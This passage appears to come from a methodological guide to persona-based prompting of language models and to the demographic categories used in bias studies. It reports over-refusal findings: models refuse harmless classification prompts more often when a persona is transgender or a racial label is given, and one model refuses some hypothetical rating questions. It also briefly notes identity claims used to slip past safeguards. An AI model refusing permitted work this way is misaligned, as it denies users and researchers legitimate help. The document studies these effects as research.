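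| Task and label | Real difference | Shift caused by the label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, and the models exaggerated the difference. Women's ratings were almost the same as the overall average, so an accurate model would hardly have changed its answers when told to judge as a woman. When the models judged politeness, the Asian label shifted their ratings in the wrong direction.

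A demographic label can bring a model's ratings closer to human ratings without capturing anything about the group. Without a label, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58). Most labels raised the ratings, which brought them closer to the human ones, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved them in the direction in which the group actually differed. An evaluator who reports only the improved similarity would therefore overstate how well the models captured group differences.

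By contrast, labels improved the predictions of 10 of the 11 base models, which had no instruction training, and on average every group benefited. Instruction training is therefore a likely source of the uneven effects. But it also improved the models' predictions overall, so going back to base models would make predictions worse for everyone.

### Why adding attributes can lower agreement

If "woman" is too crude a description, one option is to add more attributes. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of the attributes in five human-rated datasets on five open models. For four of the datasets, they measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

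Agreement was usually highest when the prompt included zero to three attributes. In the toxicity data, which record eight attributes, prompts with all eight never performed best. On politeness, adding race alone lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. Results varied greatly by model. On emotion identification, adding age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, while every demographic prompt made Gemma and DeepSeek perform worse.

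The comparison is slightly unfair to long descriptions. Eight attributes allow 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so the best set of three is more likely to do well by luck. But luck alone would favour sets of four, since there are 70 of those, and it can't explain why adding race made politeness predictions so much worse.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues looked for an explanation in the human ratings. An attribute's overall influence on people's ratings did not predict whether the attribute helped a model, but some datasets had only five attributes, so even a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. Two other properties seemed to matter together, namely whether a simple classifier can learn which words affect each subgroup's ratings and whether the subgroups respond to those words in the same direction. If a word makes liberals rate a comment as more toxic and conservatives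 rate it as less toxic, a model has to adjust in opposite directions for the two labels. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models often push ratings the same way whatever the label, which would make them fail in such cases.

The toxicity data are unusual in recording "lgbtq_status". Mistral did best when this attribute was combined with political affiliation, which raised kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. But because the attribute groups gay, bisexual and transgender raters together, nobody can tell which of them the improvement applies to.

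### How the wording changes the persona

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine ways of introducing a persona to five open models. They addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asked it to think of such a person, or presented an interview in which the persona states their identity. They conveyed that identity with a plain description, a survey-style category, or a title and surname. The personas covered 15 groups, which combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders, including non-binary.

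When the models described themselves in character, non-binary personas gave the least varied answers. The words most typical of White non-binary personas included "gender", "identity" and "pronouns", while those for White men included "outdoor", "computer" and "beer". The interview format and the names both reduced these patterns. This part of the study did not compare the self-descriptions with those of real people. It relies on the reasonable assumption that self-descriptions should not differ much by race or gender.

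The researchers compared the models' answers with human answers to 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. When the prompt described the identity in words, the best model, OLMo-2-7B, had an average distance of 0.12 from the human answers with the interview format and 0.14 with direct instructions. With names, the distance was 0.14 in every format, so the evidence for using names comes mainly from the self-descriptions. Two larger models did worse than random answers, which had a distance of 0.25. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases. It often identified the group's majority opinion correctly but didn't represent the people who disagreed.

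The survey comparison covered only eight of the 15 groups because the human data had no category for non-binary or Middle Eastern people. Sun and colleagues left out non-binary people for a similar reason. These studies can therefore show that non-binary personas give repetitive answers, but not how far those answers are from what non-binary people think.

### The case that personas misportray and flatten groups

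Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that such failures follow from how developers train language models. Internet text rarely states its author's identity. When a phrase such as "a non-binary person" appears, the writer may well be someone outside the group. A model trained on this text may imitate what outsiders think of a group, which the researchers call misportrayal.

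They tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. Some people answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set of answers was closer to those of four models. When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, non-binary personas gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 16 of 24 comparisons, and personas with impaired vision did so in 18. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

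On that question, the models misportrayed White people most often, in 23 of 24 comparisons. The researchers suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so much of the text that names it comes from others. Misportrayal therefore also affects groups that aren't marginalized, though Wang and colleagues argue that it harms marginalized groups more because others have so often spoken for them. They found no such misportrayal when the models judged toxicity or rewrote sentences more positively, tasks that leave less room for a persona to show.

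The second criticism is flattening, meaning that a model's answers vary less than a group's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of five possible positions across 100 answers. The models often wrote about non-binary people having their pronouns ignored, whereas one participant described using both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature to make the wording more random did not solve the problem. GPT-4 became incoherent before its opinions became as varied as people's.

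Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to a training objective that rewards likely text. This part of their argument is weaker, because a model that met the objective perfectly would produce each answer as often as it occurs in the training text. Instruction training is a more plausible cause, because all four models they tested were chat models, and Occhipinti and colleagues found that base models spread probability far more evenly over the answers than instruction-tuned ones.

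Flattening persists in models newer than those from 2023. Sharma and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.4, the personas of 627 women who had had abortions, and asked how often each woman had withheld information about her abortion from someone close to her. No model ever chose "Never", though 36% of the women in the original survey did. All five models also gave women with only a high school education higher isolation scores than women with some college, although the survey found the opposite. The survey dates from 2011 and recruited patients at American clinics, so the education result is weaker evidence than the absence of "Never" answers.

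The third objection in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* is that identity prompts essentialize people by treating a category as a fixed explanation of what they think. A researcher who only wants varied answers can avoid this by using random personas with details such as a favourite meal or a cat. On most of the models tested, these produced a wider range of ideas than demographic personas.

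### Whether richer personas solve the problem

Defenders of personas can argue that these failures come from using demographic labels alone, and that a model would do better if given a person's values and experiences. Li and Conrad (2026), in *Persona-Based Simulation of Human Opinion at Population Scale*, used people's social-media posts to build personas that included personality traits, beliefs and life stories. These personas matched the answers of a representative American panel better than demographic personas did, and the variation in their answers was more like that among real people.

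In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues turned people's survey answers about religion, authority and similar subjects into short descriptions of their values. Across ten countries and territories, models predicted average answers to other questions better from these descriptions than from age, gender and education. The models' answers still varied much less than people's until the researchers applied a statistical correction.

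Richer personas help less consistently when the aim is to reproduce differences between groups. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which personas based on interviews and surveys matched people's answers 86% as consistently as people matched their own earlier answers, compared with 74% for personas based on demographics alone. In the 2026 paper's own tests, though, richer personas did not consistently improve estimates of the gap between political parties. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.748 for full personas and 0.746 for demographics alone, although the full personas were better at distinguishing between individuals.

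Some errors are too large to fix by adding detail to a persona. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared Korean personas with real respondents on a question about environmental priorities. Among the real respondents, 68% chose one of two answers. The model did so 100% of the time with no persona, 95% with demographics and 90% with a full persona, which was still 22 points too high.

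Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that the problem is the fixed profile. A resident who ignores an official flood warning may leave at once when a neighbour knocks, but the profile entry "distrusts authorities" leaves this out. They prove, under two assumptions, that no fixed persona can reproduce how a particular person's behaviour changes with the situation. The assumptions matter because a detailed profile could include the fact that the person trusts neighbours more than officials. Their alternative, which chooses a role such as parent or employee to suit the situation, also captured almost none of this individual variation in tests.

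The evidence supports using values and life history to predict what individuals will say, but it doesn't show that this information reliably reproduces differences between groups such as men and women. All the successful examples here started with data from real people, so richer personas reduce the need to ask people questions but don't remove it.

### What imitation can reveal about treatment

How well a model imitates a group does not show whether it treats members of that group equally. The "Black" label made GPT-4 worse at predicting Black raters' judgments of politeness, but GPT-4 might still give Black users the same help as everyone else. A model could also predict perfectly how people without a high school diploma answer a survey and still talk down to a user who mentions not having one.

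The two uses also have different standards of success. When a model speaks as a woman, its answers should change by as much as women's answers really differ, but when it helps a woman open a shed lock, its answers should not depend on her gender.

A model told to judge "as a gay man" whether replies to gay users are condescending may not rate them as gay men would. In the studies of offensiveness, demographic labels made model judges' ratings less like those of several of the groups named, though none of these studies compared a judge with gay men in particular. Gay men should rate at least a sample of the replies so that the evaluator can measure how closely the model agrees with them.

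A stereotype could still affect both kinds of test. If a model associates women with taking offence easily, it might overestimate how offensive women would rate a comment and also soften its feedback to women. An evaluator could check for softer feedback by asking for criticism of the same cover letter after "I'm a woman" and after "I'm a man", and comparing how many real faults each reply mentions.

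## Judging what a study can claim from the categories it used

Readers can work out which conclusions a published study supports by checking which groups it included. This often means finding the exact categories in the methods section or an appendix, because the abstract may use a broad word such as "gender" or "queer". The five studies below range from one that compares two genders to one that compares seven separate groups, and two of the five pool several groups into one.

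### "Man" and "woman" in a test of illegal requests

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, studied how often models help users who want to do something illegal, and whether this depends on who is asking. They built 5,747 requests from Chinese and American court judgments. For the gender test, they inserted "As a man" or "As a woman" into each request, and GPT-4o judged whether the reply gave any assistance. The safety rate is the share of replies that gave no assistance.

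None of the differences between men and women was statistically significant:

| Model | Requests | 95% interval for the gender gap in safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chinese | −4.4 to 0.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese | −5.0 to 0.2 points |
| GPT-4o | American | −1.6 to 3.5 points |
| o3-mini | American | −2.0 to 2.5 points |

Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that all the models gave more illicit help to women than to men. The intervals don't fit that description well. The Chinese intervals lie mostly below zero and the American ones mostly above it, so the models leaned in opposite directions unless the researchers subtracted in a different order for each country.

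The table does support the claim that, for these models and requests, changing "man" to "woman" probably moved the safety rate by no more than about 5 points, and by no more than 2.5 points for o3-mini. The significance tests treated the two sets of replies as unrelated, although every request appeared in both versions. Pairing the replies by request could have made the analysis more precise, and might have confirmed a small gap for DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.07) or made one less likely.

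The study does not support the claim that a user's gender makes no difference. It included no non-binary or transgender users, and the prompts never stated a user's sexual orientation.

Even a clear gap would be hard to describe as bias for or against women. In a test of harmless requests, the group that gets more help is better off. Here the researchers regard extra help as a harm because it exposes the user to legal risk. Combining both kinds of test into a single "gender bias" score would therefore add up results with opposite meanings.

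### Five genders and no sexual orientation

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues wanted to know how much personas contribute to false refusals, compared with the choice of model, task and wording. Their gender levels were "a man", "a woman", "a transgender man", "a transgender woman" and "a non-binary person". Each of the five appeared in between 8,300 and 8,600 prompts per model. Four of the levels form a square, with these average refusal rates over 16 models and three tasks:

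| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender status not stated | 4.32% | 4.53% |
| Transgender | 8.28% | 8.43% |

Adding the word "transgender" raised refusals by about 4 points for both men and women, so there was almost no interaction. In a regression that accounts for model, task and wording, the odds of a refusal were about four times as high for each transgender persona as for its counterpart, and about twice as high for the non-binary persona as for "a man".

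The top row of the table doesn't describe cisgender people, because "a man" doesn't specify whether he is transgender. The 4-point difference could come from mentioning transgender status at all, even to say that someone is cisgender, and the results for race make that explanation plausible. The models refused 14.67% of prompts about "a Black person" and 12.34% of prompts about "a White person", both well above the rates for transgender personas. Mentioning race seems to have increased refusals, whichever race it was.

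The average also hides large differences between models. Six of the 16 never refused the offensiveness task without a persona and hardly ever refused it with one. Qwen1.5-32B refused 16.33% of prompts about the non-binary persona, 15.29% for the transgender man and 14.67% for the transgender woman. The non-binary persona had the worst result in that model, but not in the regression over all 16. The researchers concluded that the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona.

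These categories support the claim that, on average across these open models, mentioning that a persona is transgender roughly doubled refusals. The study can't support claims about gay, lesbian or bisexual people, because no persona had a stated orientation and "a man" could be gay or straight. The result also doesn't show that models refuse transgender users more often, because the prompts asked how a transgender person would classify a text, and the person refused was a researcher with a classification task.

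### Seven groups rated separately

Ostrow and Lopez asked whether models reproduce people's stereotypes of women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. In 2024, they had 97 people and three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 7B) rate how society sees each group's warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes. They also asked both to list words that society associates with each group. The models also described characters from each group and wrote stories about them.

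In the ratings from people and GPT, nonbinary people stood apart from gay men, lesbians and bisexual people, whose scores were close together. Llama gave nonbinary and bisexual people almost identical ratings. The models' ratings were more favourable overall, and Gemini's followed a different pattern. These are some of the words that people gave most often:

| Group | Frequent words |
|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | confused, weird, brave, lost |
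| Bisexual people | confused, kind, insecure, promiscuous |
| Gay men | flamboyant, weak, kind, loud |
| Lesbians | masculine, strong, manly, loving |

A single "LGBTQ" level would have averaged "weak" with "strong" and "flamboyant" with "masculine", producing a description that matches none of the groups' stereotypes. It would also have hidden the researchers' main finding about minorities, which is that nonbinary and bisexual people attract the most negative stereotypes. The difference also appeared in fiction. In one model's story, villagers condemned a bisexual character as "a deviant", while GPT and Gemini used "love" more than any other word in texts about gay men, lesbians and bisexual people. If the researchers had pooled these three groups and looked only at the most common word, the portrayals would have seemed fairly positive.

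Even when a study lists groups separately, comparing them may not isolate the effect of one attribute. "Bisexual" and "heterosexual" differ only in orientation, and "gay men" and "lesbians" differ mainly in gender. But comparing "lesbians" with "heterosexual people" changes the orientation and specifies a gender. Comparing "lesbians" with "women" compares a group with a larger one that includes it. Without a "heterosexual women" category, the study can't isolate the effect of orientation among women.

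The evidence supports the claim that these models reproduced much of the human pattern for these seven labels. The models' safety settings were turned off because Gemini had refused about a third of the prompts in a pilot, so the claim applies to models run that way.

The title *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* is broader than the paper's evidence. Transgender people are a gender minority, but they are not one of the seven groups. Ostrow and Lopez acknowledge that their list is incomplete and name several missing identities, including pansexual and gender fluid but not transgender. The study also doesn't test how a model would answer a lesbian who asked it for help. A model could repeat a stereotype when asked what society thinks and still give her good advice.

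### A mixed group of LGBTQIA+ users

Callihoo and colleagues, whose mental-health study came up earlier, asked how stating an identity changes ChatGPT 5.3's answers. They collected three replies to each of their 50 questions with no added identity, a straight one and a varying LGBTQIA+ one, or 450 replies in all. This is the number of questions, out of 50, on which each behaviour appeared:

| Behaviour | No added identity | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
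|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the user's identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| Focuses on identity unnecessarily | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Discriminatory treatment | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Incomplete answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers counted a behaviour for a question if it appeared in at least one of the three replies. They counted an unnecessary focus on identity for nine questions, so it appeared in between 9 and 27 of the 150 replies, or 6% to 18%. The count therefore gives only a range for how often a user would see such a reply.

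The difference between 39 and 2 is far too large to be chance, and the slight difference in wording between "I identify as straight" and "I am a lesbian" is unlikely to explain it. The difference between 2 and 0 in discriminatory treatment could easily be chance, but the two cases are still worth reading. In one, a gay man asked how to cope with depression caused by chronic pain, and ChatGPT told him not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man".

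The paper gives no separate counts for the gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer and transgender versions. All four replies that it quotes from the LGBTQIA+ condition went to a gay man or a lesbian. The results therefore show that ChatGPT 5.3 mentioned identity much more often after this mixture of statements than after "I identify as straight", but not whether it did so for transgender users. The researchers have published all 450 replies, so someone could count them by identity, although each identity would have only a handful of questions.

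The paper's one quoted example about bisexuality involves a user who never said she was bisexual. A woman asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop and whether her medication might be causing them. Her question came from the version with no added identity and stated only her gender. ChatGPT replied that being bisexual isn't something that "comes and goes", and answered as if she were worried about her sexuality.

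Callihoo and colleagues treat this as an identity that the model invented, and call it the most striking error of its kind in their data. It would be a serious failure, since hearing voices can need urgent medical attention. But the reply reads like an answer to the same question with "I am bisexual" in front of it. The result would look the same if the app had carried over information from another chat, or if someone had pasted the reply into the wrong cell of the spreadsheet. One case can't show how often ChatGPT does this, or that women are especially likely to experience it. Running the question again many times with the app's memory turned off would help to settle the cause.

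"No added identity" is a more accurate name for this baseline than "no identity" because real questions contain personal details. The question in this example mentioned the user's gender. Others might mention a husband or a girlfriend, which would also hint at the user's orientation.

### "Queer" and "non-queer" characters

Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, asked whether models write about a narrower range of topics when someone in the conversation is queer. They had four open models role-play scenes about housing, medical care, friendship, recommendation letters and work, and collected 18,600 replies for each model and setting. The descriptions fell into three groups:

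- **Unmarked:** "man", "woman" and "person".
- **Marked non-queer:** nine phrases that combine "cis", "cisgender" or "straight" with one of those nouns.
- **Queer:** 20 phrases, such as "trans man", "nonbinary person" and "gay woman".

In one scene, a friend asks about holiday plans. When playing a cis man, Gemma 3 wrote about a small gathering with his ageing parents. When playing a gay man, it wrote a complaint about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Neither reply would be remarkable by itself, so the researchers looked for patterns across thousands of replies. In every setting, the mix of topics differed significantly between the queer group and each of the other two groups, although the recommendation letters shared many themes.

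They also removed the identity words from a sample of texts and asked LGBTQ+ annotators to guess whether each one was about a queer person. From the guesses, they estimated that 38% of Gemma's texts about queer people and 74% of Llama 3.3's still contained a clear sign that the person was queer. They counted "undecided" as a guess of "queer", but counting it as "not queer" barely changes the estimates (37% and 70%).

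A third test is less convincing. The researchers trained a simple classifier to sort the texts into the three groups by their words. For Qwen3.5's conversations between friends, it correctly identified 81% of the queer texts, 66% of the marked non-queer ones and 33% of the unmarked ones. But 20 of the 32 phrases are in the queer group, and a classifier that usually predicts the largest group will do well on that group even if the group's texts are not distinctive. The annotators' results don't have this problem because they saw equal numbers of queer and non-queer texts.

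Together, the topic analysis and the annotations are good evidence that these models brought up identity more often for this collection of queer phrases. The makeup of the collection limits any further claim. Twelve of the 20 phrases contain "trans", "transgender", "nonbinary" or "genderqueer", five contain "gay" or "lesbian", three contain "queer", and none contains "bisexual".

This matters most in the medical scenes. The researchers report that conversations with queer patients were disproportionately about sexual health or medical transition, and that "hormone" and "transition" were among the words most typical of the queer group. The 12 phrases about gender probably account for most of the talk of hormones, so a reader can't conclude that the models would mention hormones to a gay man with a broken arm.

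The comparison groups have a similar weakness. A cis man can be gay, and a straight woman can be transgender, so a phrase in the "non-queer" group can describe someone who is queer. The holiday example compares two men but specifies whether one is transgender and the other's orientation. "Straight man" would have been the right counterpart for "gay man".

In half of the scene templates, the model had to play the person with the stated identity, and in the other half, the user had that identity. The published results combine the two, so they don't show how much of the difference a queer user would encounter.

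### Four recurring errors

A result for a pooled category may not apply to every group in it, as Dutch and German tests of stereotyping show. In the Dutch results from Beuk and Spanakis, where 50 is neutral, sentences with the label "LGBTQ" averaged 46 across 13 models. The average was 74 for "transgender", 79 for "non-binary" and 37 for "gay". Applying the "LGBTQ" result to these groups would give a score far too low for the first two and too high for the third. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The "LGBTQ" label scored below 50 in all but one of eight models, while "transgender" and "non-binary" had the highest averages.

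Pooling groups is less of a problem when researchers also publish the separate results. In the study of illegal requests, Wang and colleagues combined four groups of Americans as "non-White". A supplement gives the rate for each group, so readers can check whether the pooled gap holds for all four.

A study that compares only men and women can miss differences involving other gender categories. In the results from Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, refusal rates for "a man" and "a woman" differed by only 0.2 points, so a study with just those two personas would probably have reported no effect of gender. The transgender personas, in the same models and tasks, had nearly twice the refusal rate. The evidence from a two-persona study would therefore support "we found no difference between 'a man' and 'a woman'", but not "we found no gender bias".

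**Reading silence about a group as a sign that it is safe.** Every one of the five studies leaves out or pools at least one group that a reader might care about:

| Study | Non-binary | Transgender | Gay or lesbian | Bisexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Separate | Separate | Absent | Absent |
| Ostrow and Lopez | Separate | Absent | Separate | Separate |
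| Callihoo and colleagues | Not listed | Pooled | Pooled | Pooled |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Pooled | Pooled | Pooled | Absent |

Only one of the five studies reports a separate result for bisexual people, and that result is among the most negative in the study. The lack of a separate result in the other four is a gap in the evidence, and a summary that lists only the groups with reported problems would make bisexual people look unaffected.

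Wang and colleagues treat the effect of a label as an effect on users when they conclude that older people, racial minorities and people in low-prestige jobs are more likely to get unlawful guidance. Their evidence comes from prompts with phrases such as "As an elderly person", which few elderly people would put in a request. Their conclusion would need evidence about what people in these groups actually write.

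The researchers also warn that a malicious user could claim one of these identities to get around a model's safeguards. The same evidence supports that warning much better, because anyone can type the phrase, whatever their age or job. A label effect can therefore be important in itself, if the conclusion is about people who use the label.

### Questions for a reviewer

1. What exact words did the model receive for each level? If the paper gives only category names, ask for the full prompts.
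2. Could one person truthfully fit both sides of a comparison, as a gay cisgender man fits both "cis man" and "gay man"?
3. Does the comparison change one characteristic, or does it also add a gender, an orientation or the mere mention of a sensitive subject?
4. If a level pools several groups, how much does each one contribute, and are there separate results?
5. Which groups do the title and conclusion cover that the levels do not?
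6. Does the stated identity belong to the user, to a character the model plays, or to a group the model is describing?
7. If the authors report no difference, how large a difference do their intervals leave possible?
8. Does the conclusion still sound as important when the exact prompt wording replaces the name of the group? If "transgender people face more refusals" has to become "prompts asking how a transgender person would label a text get more refusals", the authors should use the second version.

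## Reporting the categories and their limits

Most researchers who test for gender bias with only two genders acknowledge this limitation. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from four leading venues. Of these, 151 dealt with gender, and 138 of the 151 treated it as binary. Researchers named this as a limitation in 114 of those 138 papers. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), an earlier survey of 304 papers, reports that most of them also treated gender as binary.

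Researchers can report these limits in a limitations section, which ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language processing, made mandatory in 2022 and 2023. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, found that only 95 of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule by 2025 lacked the section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere.

Stating a limitation helps readers only if the authors also narrow their claims to match it. If a paper mentions only on its last page that a test covered just men and women, but its title and abstract describe results about "gender bias", most readers will remember the broader claim. The checklist for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reprinted in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), says that the abstract and introduction should include important limitations, and that claims should reflect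 how far the results are likely to generalize.

Researchers whose papers Ghosh and Wilson reviewed often explained that the available labelled datasets record only two genders. That is a fair reason when a study reuses such a dataset, but a poor one for a prompt test, where the evaluator writes the labels and can add "The user is non-binary". Ghosh and Wilson also warn that if researchers keep testing and correcting the same one or two characteristics, developers may build systems that treat men and women alike but remain unfair to everyone the tests left out.

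### What a useful limitation contains

In a useful limitation, the authors state:

1. the construct they meant to vary, such as sexual orientation
2. the words they used for it
3. the groups that those words leave out or merge
4. how this could change the result, and in which direction if they can tell
5. which sentence of the conclusion is narrower as a result

The last two take the most thought, and authors often leave them out. Three published studies show what that costs.

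*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examines stories about fictional workers written by four versions of the open model OLMo 3, taken from successive stages of its training. The prompt stated the worker's gender in half of the study, and the model chose it in the other half. The researchers compared the model's choices with US labour statistics, which count only men and women. They give this as their reason for using two genders, and say the study cannot show how models represent non-binary people. Giving a specific reason is much better than a general apology, because readers can check it.

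But this reason applies to only half of the study. When the prompt stated a gender, the researchers compared stories with other stories, so the labour statistics did not limit them to two levels of gender. A non-binary level would have added 30 worker profiles to the 60 they used.

The restriction also affects the half to which the reason does apply. A classifier labelled each worker "male", "female" or "none", and the researchers excluded "none" when they calculated the odds that the model had chosen a woman. The result therefore would not show whether later training led the model to write about more non-binary workers. According to the abstract, every later training stage raised the odds of a female label. That sentence would have been accurate with the qualifier "among stories labelled male or female".

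Education also had only two levels in this study, with and without a university degree. "No university" groups people who left school at sixteen with people who have vocational diplomas. The limitations section doesn't discuss these levels, although education had a larger effect than gender. A degree made the stories more favourable to the worker by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with a gender difference of 0.20 in the model before post-training.

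Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, are unusually careful about terms. They define gender as the social category that a model attributes to a writer, and they make no claims about sex. They use "girl" and "boy" for children and "woman" and "man" for adults, and say they avoid "female" and "male". However, they use "female writers" and "female targets" in their abstract. The abstract should follow the paper's definitions too, because many people read only the abstract.

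Well-defined categories can also be coded badly. In the first of two experiments, the researchers asked ten models to guess who had written a phrase, and coded each answer as 1 for a girl, 0 for a boy and 0.5 for a non-binary writer. Ten non-binary answers therefore have the same average as five answers of "girl" and five of "boy". A separate count of non-binary answers would have distinguished the two cases.

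The second experiment asked whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The closing discussion mentions that the prompts used one language and one scenario, but not that they included only two genders.

Bolzoni and Capraro report refusals for each level, so readers can estimate how another limitation, leaving refusals out of the averages, affects the results. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 16 of 50 times when asked about abusing a woman and never when asked about abusing a man. Without the refusals, its average ratings on a seven-point scale of agreement were 4.79 for the woman and 5.06 for the man. If each refusal counted as the strongest disagreement, the woman's average would fall to about 3.6, and the gap would grow from 0.3 to 1.5 points. A refusal may not mean disagreement, but leaving refusals out probably makes the gap look too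 small.

An older study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Sun and colleagues, 2024), has a good reporting format but some mistakes in its text. The researchers asked the model to suggest jobs for people. They listed gender and sexuality separately, printed their prompt templates, and gave the rate of stereotyped answers for every level and for prompts that left the category out. Readers can use those rates to check the paper's claim that men were the only gender not subject to bias. The rate for "man" was 54.6%, significantly above the 49.8% for prompts that stated no gender. The rate for "trans man" was 51.3%, which was not significantly above that baseline.

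Kotek and colleagues write in their discussion that only "white, straight, non-religious, cis men" escaped stereotyped suggestions, but none of their prompts used the word "cis". Their limitations section lists "cis person" among the sexualities the study left out, although "cis" means not transgender and isn't a sexuality. They could correct both sentences without collecting new data.

### What the checklists catch

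The best-known guidelines for reporting gender, the SAGER guidelines, come from medicine. A panel of 13 experts wrote them for the European Association of Science Editors, and Heidari, Babor and colleagues (2016) present them in *Sex and Gender Equity in Research*. *The importance of integrating gender differences in nursing research* reports that the World Health Organization has adopted them and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors endorses them.

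SAGER goes through a paper part by part, and most of its advice carries over to prompt tests:

- **Title and abstract:** If a study includes only one sex or gender, both should say so. A test with two could likewise put "between men and women" in its title. That helps readers because, as Hafner and colleagues object, researchers divide work on gender between the headings "gender" and "LGBTQ".
- **Methods:** Authors should justify leaving out any group and say how they determined sex, for example by self-report. In a prompt test, the equivalent is the cue.
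- **Results:** Authors should give results for each group whether or not they differ, along with the number of people who dropped out. The equivalent of a dropout is a refusal or an invalid answer.
- **Discussion:** Authors who did not analyse gender should explain why and say how this affects the interpretation.

The SAGER guidelines make no explicit recommendations about transgender and other gender-diverse people, because most medical studies include too few of them to detect differences. Prompt tests rarely have this problem. None of the SAGER items covers sexual orientation.

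Cavanaugh and Abu Hussein (2020), in *Do journals instruct authors to address sex and gender in psychological science?*, found that only eight of the American Psychological Association's 89 journals told authors to address sex or gender. None mentioned doing so in the results or discussion, where authors need to adjust their claims to reflect limitations. In *Improving How Orthopaedic Journals Report Research Outcomes Based on Sex and Gender*, a group of orthopaedic editors agree to consider having reviewers ask authors who did not separate their data by sex or gender to explain why in the limitations section.

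Two newer checklists are specific to language models. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas. Gender appeared in 25 of them, education in 14 and sexual orientation in three. In 41, the main text did not discuss whether the personas were representative. Its checklist covers the task, the target population, how the researchers built the personas, whether the set-up resembles real use, and whether the complete set of personas is public. Some of the repositories examined in the review contained only examples.

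An evaluator answering the question about real use would notice that few people would write "The user is LGBTQ", as the invented test does. But the checklist covers only which attributes a study included, not whether an attribute's levels overlap, so "male, female, LGBTQ" could pass. Batzner and colleagues make a similar mistake in their own table, which lists "non-binary gender" as a separate attribute from "gender". Evaluators should also check for overlapping levels.

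Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and wrote a checklist in eight parts. They designed it for the ability or behaviour that a benchmark measures, so in a demographic test it is worth going through twice, once for the outcome (such as refusal) and once for the demographic variable. These parts are the most useful for the variable:

- **Definition:** Authors define the construct precisely, name what they exclude and measure its components separately. A single "LGBTQ" level fails the last requirement.
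- **Statistics:** They justify the sample size and report the uncertainty of every main score. Only 16% of the benchmarks had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.
- **Error analysis:** They check whether something other than the construct explains the failures, such as the oddness of a personal disclosure before a question about a lock.
- **Validity:** They explain why the chosen wording suits the construct, and what they gave up by choosing it.

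Bean and colleagues accept that a study may combine several measures of one concept when no single measure is good enough. In a prompt test, this could justify averaging results across several cues for gay men if the cues agree, but not averaging results for gay men with those for non-binary people. Bean and colleagues also recommend including the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every skipped item. Writing an entry such as "no non-binary level, because the labour statistics have none" would have prompted Gadhia and colleagues to ask whether the reason held for both halves of their study.

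### What to report

The right-hand column below describes the invented test, in which the model refused 10% of the unchanged requests, 10% after "The user is educated" and 14% after "The user is uneducated".

| Report | In the invented test |
|---|---|
| Construct | Gender; sexual orientation and transgender status, merged; education |
| Exact strings | "The user is male", "The user is female", "The user is LGBTQ", "The user is educated", "The user is uneducated", each before the request |
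| Levels | Two for gender; "LGBTQ", which overlaps with both; two for education |
| Groups with no level of their own | Gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender, non-binary, straight and cisgender people; every specific qualification |
| Reference level | The unchanged request; "male" and "educated" for differences between users |
| Cue | One label per level, in the third person; no check of what the model inferred |
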